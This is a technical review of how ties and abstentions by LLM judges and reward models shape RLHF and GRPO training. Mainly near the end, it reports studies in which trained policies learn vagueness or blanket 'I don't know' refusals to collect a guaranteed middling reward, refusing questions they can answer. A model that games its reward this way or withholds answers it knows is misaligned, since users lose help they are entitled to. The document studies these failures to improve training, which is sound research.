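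Kadekodi and colleagues applied the method to five datasets of votes, ratings and rankings. Even at the largest permitted τ, it produced a complete ranking for only one, in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. That ranking required τ = 0.48, so nearly half the people disagreed with some part of it. On a dataset with 175 items, the method left 95.5% of pairs unordered. Removing or reversing 10% of individual preferences never inverted any of the comparisons the method did make, whereas reversals inverted up to 19% of the comparisons in a Borda ranking of basketball players.

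They also trained a small model to detect toxic chatbot conversations, using labels from five people, and tested it against the judgements of 118 others. The error was 39.9% with tiered labels and 44.5% with Borda labels, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests the tiers carry useful information, but the model was a classifier, not a reward model for training a policy.

Most preference datasets are too sparse for this method. It conservatively treats a missing judgement as indifference, so a dataset with one label per pair would produce a single tier. A developer would need many people to judge the same pairs, or a model that predicts their judgements.

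### Does declining to choose serve pluralism?

The case for ties and abstentions is that a narrow majority shouldn't decide for everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Optimization magnifies this difference. With β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the starting odds of a direct answer by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the starting policy gave each kind of answer half the time, the trained policy would give direct answers 98% of the time. Leaving the pair unranked would keep the split even.

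But abstaining preserves the starting policy's habits, as it does for incomparable answers. If the policy started out giving direct answers 90% of the time, the 40% who want caveats would still rarely get them. The same position paper cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) that language models' opinions match those of liberal, educated, Western groups more closely than those of others. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than those of people in five countries. Abstention is therefore not neutral, though it may do less harm than ordinary training, which can make a model's answers less representative of the population, according to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

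Ali and colleagues also come closest to directly comparing the options. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on five-point scales, with about three people per reply. At least two raters differed on roughly 85% of the replies. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
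|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | 0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous replies, a form of abstention, did worst by far, but it left fewer than 300 of the 1,761 replies, so the lack of data could explain the result. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both reduce each reply to one rating, and averaging did clearly better. Averaging keeps a contested reply but moves it toward the middle of the scale, much as a tie does. However, less toxicity doesn't mean that people with different tastes are better served.

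A developer can learn several reward functions instead of adopting the majority's verdict or abstaining. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that fit one function per group, one per user, or a small set whose votes match the observed split. With the last method, five functions would represent a 60/40 split with three that score direct answers higher and two that score answers with caveats higher. The outcome also depends on how the developer uses these functions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target even when it takes diversity into account.

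When users as a group are evenly split between two responses, a personalized reward model can still predict which one an individual prefers. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 users in four equal groups with opposing tastes, such as for elementary or PhD-level explanations. They trained a separate copy of a reward model on each user's data and repeatedly averaged the copies into one shared model. The shared model predicted users' choices only 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. After ten more training steps on a user's own comparisons, accuracy rose to 93.5%, slightly higher than the 91.5% for models that started from one shared only within the user's group.

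The shared model had learned to tell the styles apart, but its margins were small, so a little personal data could reverse them. A model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons also started at chance, but its margins were about seven times as large, and the ten steps raised its accuracy only to 52.2%. Near-equal scores can therefore be a good starting point for personalization if the model still represents the difference people disagree about. However, each simulated user supplied about 1,300 comparisons, far more than most real users would.

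Minorities may benefit least. When Kim and colleagues made the groups unequal, the shared model moved toward the majority, and users in the smaller groups found it harder to correct. Sampling equally from each group during training restored the balance. *PAFO* (2026) describes the same bias in personalized reward models trained on pooled data. Its method trains them further on each minority group's comparisons, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), models of individual annotators were more accurate for people who agreed with others. The number of labels a person supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more data from someone with unusual views may not be enough.

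*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that leading reward models struggle to choose between answers that are equal in general quality and differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. For these pairs, a reward model would need to output a tie when the user is unknown and a winner when the user's needs are known.

Some choices have to be the same for everyone, such as how the policy replies to a beginner it knows nothing about. For these, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of personalized reward models, each combining a few shared reward functions with one annotator's weights. A jury of 50 data analysts and 50 web designers would still split evenly over Python and JavaScript, but the developer could see what divides them and reward the policy for asking the beginner what they want to build.

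## What ties and abstentions do to the policy being trained

A verdict other than "A" or "B" affects the policy only through the reward the developer assigns to it. If a jury splits evenly over the Python and JavaScript answers, for example, the developer could give both a reward of 0.5, and training would not favour either. How the developer sets these rewards matters a great deal, because most training methods compare an answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

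### Equal scores and nearly equal scores

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the beginner and all of them score 0.50. Every score equals the group's mean, so GRPO gives each reply an advantage of zero, and the rewards produce no update. Now suppose the scores are 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. The mean is still 0.50, and GRPO divides each score's difference from it by the standard deviation, about 0.007. This gives advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.50, 1.50, −0.50 and 0.50 would give the same advantages, although the gaps are a hundred times wider.

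A constant of 0.0001 in GRPO's denominator lowers the advantage only from 1.41 to 1.39 when the gaps between rewards are 0.01. The advantage would fall to 0.59 only if the gaps shrank to 0.0001. Although an exact tie has no effect on the policy, a near-tie can therefore have as much effect as a clear win, even if the 0.01 gaps are noise.

A developer can prevent this with a tie band, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a set amount. One version sets every margin inside the band to zero, then gives each reply its average margin over the others. With a band of 0.05, all the margins in the example become zero, and the group no longer changes the policy.

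The band also removes real differences. Suppose one reply is better by 0.03 and the judge's estimate of the margin has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without a band, the judge puts the better reply ahead 73% of the time. With a band of 0.05, it puts the better reply ahead 34% of the time and the worse one 5% of the time, and calls the rest ties. Wrong verdicts become rarer, but right verdicts now outnumber them by 29 percentage points instead of 45, so the policy learns less from each pair on average. If the two replies are equally good, the same band reduces the share of pairs with a false winner from 100% to 32%. Whether a band helps therefore depends on how many close pairs are really equal.

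Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, tried something similar when training an LLM judge rather than a policy. The judge scored both answers in a labeled pair several times. In one variant, a score earned a positive reward only if it was on the correct side of the other answer's scores after allowing for sampling error. This made the reward more robust but much sparser. A simpler variant, which compared each score with the other answer's average, gave the best results overall.

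Another remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example are then 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0, so a near-tie has almost no effect. But prompts on which the judge happens to use a wide range of scores then have more influence on the policy.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train AI agents to handle private information. An LLM judge compares every pair in a group of four responses and grades each comparison from −2 to +2, with 0 for a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position. A response's reward is its average grade against the other three. If one response beats another by 1 and all other pairs tie, the rewards are 0.33, −0.33, 0 and 0. If all pairs tie, the group has no effect.

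After training with the best version of this reward, 32.6% of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses neither leaked sensitive details nor left out relevant ones, up from 19.1%. In that version, the judge could read people's comments on two earlier responses to the same prompt. Without those comments, the same untrained judge made the policy worse, so the option to declare ties doesn't make up for poor judgement. The experiments don't show how much the tie grade contributed.

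### When the scores barely differ

Too many ties can slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* in terms of reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy would write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two such answers' scores, so a tied pair adds nothing to it.

Suppose the policy recommends Python half the time and JavaScript half the time. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push on each answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the reward model gives Python 1 and JavaScript 0, the push on Python is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is 50 times smaller, even though Python still ranks first.

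Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to the answers' true quality as well as to the reward model's scores. So a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy far more slowly than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model could, for instance, score the best answer far above the rest and get all the other pairs in the wrong order.

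That comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues still found that low variance slowed training, and that training with a reward model sometimes produced a better policy than training with the true reward. They also show that a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's badly, so a single benchmark score can't establish how useful it will be for training.

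The theorem applies to any difference between scores, whether or not it reflects quality. It is therefore a good argument against giving tied scores to answers of different quality, but it doesn't justify inventing differences between equally good ones. GRPO also compensates for small gaps between scores by dividing by the standard deviation, though this doesn't help with exact ties.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in which a more accurate judge trained a weaker policy. Their judges checked answers to science questions against a list of criteria. Most were "probes", small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and output the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The researchers used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, in groups of four answers,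 and GPT-4o scored the results. The table's second column shows agreement with GPT-4o on individual criteria (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
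| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the most accurate judge produced the weakest of the five policies, while training with the least accurate produced the second best. In the training groups that the researchers inspected, the 8-billion-parameter probe gave all four answers almost the same high reward, while the 1.7-billion-parameter probe gave them rewards that differed more.

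Xie and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, since they inspected just eight groups per judge. The probes in the second column also learned from more labels than the probes that served as rewards, and the final scores come from 100 questions. If the training divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as GRPO normally does, it would have magnified tiny differences between near-constant rewards instead of making the updates small. In that case, noise rather than a lack of feedback may have hurt the policy.

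### The case for making the judge compare

Many ties come from a coarse scale and hide differences that the judge can detect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how much this can worsen the judge's picks. GPT-5 scored answers to chatbot prompts one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different values. It then compared the same answers side by side, in 7,000 pairs. Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's picks achieved, which is 100% if the judge always picks the better answer.

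| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied even though the reference labels favoured one answer. The side-by-side comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy was 94.1% where the difference in quality was large and 66.3% where it was small.

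A judge that picks the better answer in 66.3% of close pairs is still useful. Picking at random is right half the time, so the judge achieves (0.663 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about a third, of the gain over random picking that a perfect judge would. Treating these pairs as ties would lose that gain. This is the best evidence for forcing a choice, provided the judge's errors on these pairs are random and don't favour some irrelevant feature.

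However, the comparison prompt allowed a tie, though GPT-5 rarely chose one. The improvement therefore came from showing the judge both answers, not from removing the tie option. The pairs also included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which inflated recovery.

The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge had to find the best of four answers by comparing all six pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for the comparisons and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Landesberg trained no policy, so it is unknown how these differences would affect training.

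A developer can also break ties by scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, and raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. For the judge in *IRPM*, averaging two scores reduced ties from 8.2% to 2.3%, and averaging eight to 0.47%. Its average benchmark accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.6% with two scores and 81.4% with eight.

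The second set of gains may be less impressive than it looks. If the benchmarks counted ties as errors, tossing a coin for each tie that disappeared would have added about 3 and 4 points, close to the actual gains of 2.4 and 4.2. Measuring accuracy on only the formerly tied pairs would test whether repeated scoring finds real differences.

### Rewarding answers that equal a reference

The online retailer Shopee trained its Compass model using a judge that can output ties. In *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025), the judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and outputs "A", "B" or "TIE" after written reasoning. The policy's answer earns 1 if it is better than or equal to the reference, and 0 if it is worse. Shopee used this reward for open-ended shopping tasks, and automatic checks for others such as code.

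The team wanted to prevent what it calls advantage flipping, where a good answer scores just below its group's mean and so gets a negative advantage. This can happen because ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models often rank answers unreliably when their scores are close to the mean. With three verdicts, two answers that both match the reference always get the same reward.

The value of a tie changes what the policy learns. Suppose one reply in a group of four is better than the reference, two are equal to it and one is worse. GRPO's advantages are then:

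| Verdict | Tie earns 1 | Tie earns 0.5 | Tie earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.58 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Equal (two replies) | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Worse | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Shopee's rule, in the second column, reinforces the equal replies as strongly as the better one, so training gives the policy no incentive to surpass the reference. Once all four replies at least match the reference, the group has no effect on training. This suits tasks such as extracting a brand name, where matching the reference is enough. For advice to a beginner, a mediocre reference would limit how good the policy could become. Counting a tie as half a win keeps the incentive to improve, while counting it as a loss makes training discourage replies as good as the reference.

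Shopee trained the judge partly on 6,000 examples labeled as ties. On an in-house test, the judge recognized 98.8% of ties and was 83.8% accurate overall, compared with 51.2% and 64.3% for the company's earlier scoring model. The finished Compass model's training also changed in many other ways, so its results don't show how much the tie verdict helped.

The same team treats groups with equal rewards as wasted computation. It removed prompts that smaller models could already solve and had the policy write more answers to each remaining prompt, which reduced the rate of such groups by 17%. It also added penalties for length and repetition. About 5% of groups still had equal rewards, and the team changed the advantages for these directly.

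Penalties of this kind act as tie-breakers, and GRPO can magnify them. If four correct answers each earn 1, but the longest loses 0.01 for its length, its advantage is −1.73 and the others get 0.58 each. This would push the policy strongly toward brevity in groups where nothing else distinguishes the answers. A developer who adds such a penalty has at least chosen the tie-breaker, unlike one whose reward model happens to prefer long answers.

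### Four ways to treat an abstention

The developer also has to decide how to score abstentions. Suppose a judge compares the policy's replies with a fixed reference. Replies that recommend one language are easy to judge and win 40% of the time, so their average reward is 0.4. The judge abstains on vague replies that praise several languages and recommend none. The developer can drop these replies, count them as half a win, penalize them or send them to another judge.

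| Treatment of vague replies | Effective reward | If clear replies win 40% | If clear replies win 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Average of the clear replies | No direct push | No direct push |
| Half a win | 0.5 | Policy becomes vaguer | Policy becomes clearer |
| Penalize | 0 | Policy becomes clearer | Policy becomes clearer |
| Send on | Second judge's verdict | Vaguer only if vague replies win more than 40% | Vaguer only if vague replies win more than 60% |

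Counting abstentions as half a win creates the most worrying incentive. If judges abstain on vague replies and clear replies win 40% of the time, vague replies earn 0.5 and clear ones 0.4, so training favours vagueness even though no judge has found a vague reply good. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, weighted by β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a vague reply by e^(0.1/β). If 10% of replies start out vague, this raises their share to 23% when β is 0.1 and to 58% when β is 0.04. The incentive reverses once clear replies win more than half the time, so the drift would be greatest on difficult questions, where the policy usually loses.

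Whether vagueness raises the policy's reward also depends on the opponent. If the judge compares the policy's replies with one another, every win for one is a loss for another, so the clear replies can't all win only 40% of the time. The average reward is then half a win, and vagueness raises the reward only for replies that would otherwise do worse than average.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards of this kind. Win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so no change in the policy can raise the group's average reward, but GRPO still trains the policy to produce answers that beat the others in the group. The paper's formulas also show why Shopee's rule would be risky without a fixed reference. If both answers in a tie received a full win, four identical answers would receive 1 each, while four that the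 judge could rank would average 0.5. Part of this reward for sameness would affect training in groups of three or more, but not in groups of two, where both answers receive the same bonus and it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Dropping a vague reply gives it an advantage of zero, as if it had earned the group's average reward. Training then neither reinforces nor penalizes the reply directly. But as training makes losing replies less probable, some of their probability can shift to vague ones.

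Penalizing vague replies removes that protection. It also discourages good replies that the judge can't assess, just as pessimistic rewards do.

Sending the reply to a second judge gives the best incentive if that judge is accurate, because the policy then gains only from replies that win. But the developer needs a good way to choose which cases to send. In Landesberg's data, choosing the cases with the smallest score margins achieved 5% of the possible gain over sending random cases. Asking the judge for a confidence interval around each score and choosing the cases with the widest intervals achieved 26%.

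All of this is reasoning from the reward formulas. Nobody seems to have trained the same policy with all four treatments and compared the results. The closest test is of a policy that can itself decline to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

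On the question set NQ-open, four of six Qwen runs ended with the model outputting "I don't know" for every question, although the reward came from an answer key. Before training, the model was right on only 26% of new questions, and the key also rejected 37–39% of the answers that a closer check found to be right. Attempting an answer therefore usually received a lower reward than the guaranteed 0.5 for abstaining.

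Ties may then have made the collapse permanent. Once all eight answers in a group are "I don't know", every reward is 0.5 and GRPO has no differences to learn from, so only the drift penalty pulls the policy back. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", the collapsed models answered 4% of new questions correctly. These results support the prediction that a policy will move toward an option with a guaranteed middling reward, but they don't show that it would learn to write answers that make a judge abstain.

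### When a judge's doubt becomes the policy's refusal

Yue and Vance mainly studied what a policy picks up from an LLM judge. They trained policies with GRPO in 814 runs of 750 questions each, then tested them on new questions. Most of the judges were about the same size as the policies. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and they used a threshold to turn that estimate into a yes or no. An answer whose estimate fell below the threshold earned 0 even if the judge thought it was probably right, so they were testing the effect of penalizing doubt.

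The threshold had to be high because at the default of 0.5, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. In the strictest setting, the researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, rejecting any with a probability of 0.98 or less. The correct answer "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic received no reward in this setting because the judge gave it a probability of 0.96.

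The training set included 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama also knew 187 former-state capitals that were not in the training set. After training, it said "I don't know" for 98% of them, but it still answered almost all questions about the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer, so training had changed its willingness to answer and left its knowledge nearly intact.

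To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced the judge with fixed verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. They did this at two levels of strictness.

| Fixed verdicts | All 12 accepted | All 12 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| As lenient as the answer key | 5% of known capitals refused | 90% refused |
| Accepting 35% of answers | 31% refused | 97% refused |

In the stricter setting, rejecting just four of the 12 answers raised refusals to 85%. Llama, the policy, also learned a general rule of refusing from differences of degree in the judge's confidence. It refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted, depending on the judge.

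Ordinary monitoring would miss this pattern of refusals. The researchers compared the judge-trained policies with others trained on an answer key that also rejected answers at random, with the same overall rate of "I don't know". Both groups refused about the same number of questions they could have answered, but the judge-trained policies concentrated their refusals on the kinds of question the judges doubted. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges shared the same doubts. With the majority vote, Qwen refused to name 85% of the capitals it had known, and Llama 95%.

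A stronger judge did help. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the answers, the trained policies refused none of the questions about these capitals, which supports sending doubtful cases to a better-informed judge. Rewards based on how often the untrained model agreed with itself also worked fairly well. If at least 20 of its 32 sampled answers to a question agreed, the researchers rewarded that answer, and otherwise only "I don't know". Policies trained this way refused about one in ten of the questions about these capitals and did nearly as well overall as those trained with the answer key.

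The other treatments would have changed the incentive too, though the researchers didn't test them. If the judge had abstained on "Rome" and the developer had counted that as half a win, the answer would have earned 0.5, the same as "I don't know", and training would have favoured neither. If the judge's probability had been the reward, "Rome" would have earned 0.96 and training would have favoured answering. But an overconfident judge would also have given many wrong answers more than 0.5, so the policy might have stopped saying "I don't know" even when it should have said it.

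These experiments used short factual questions, and Yue and Vance leave open whether the same thing happens with longer answers. They advise having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counting the rejections for each kind of question before training begins. A developer whose judge can abstain could count abstentions the same way.
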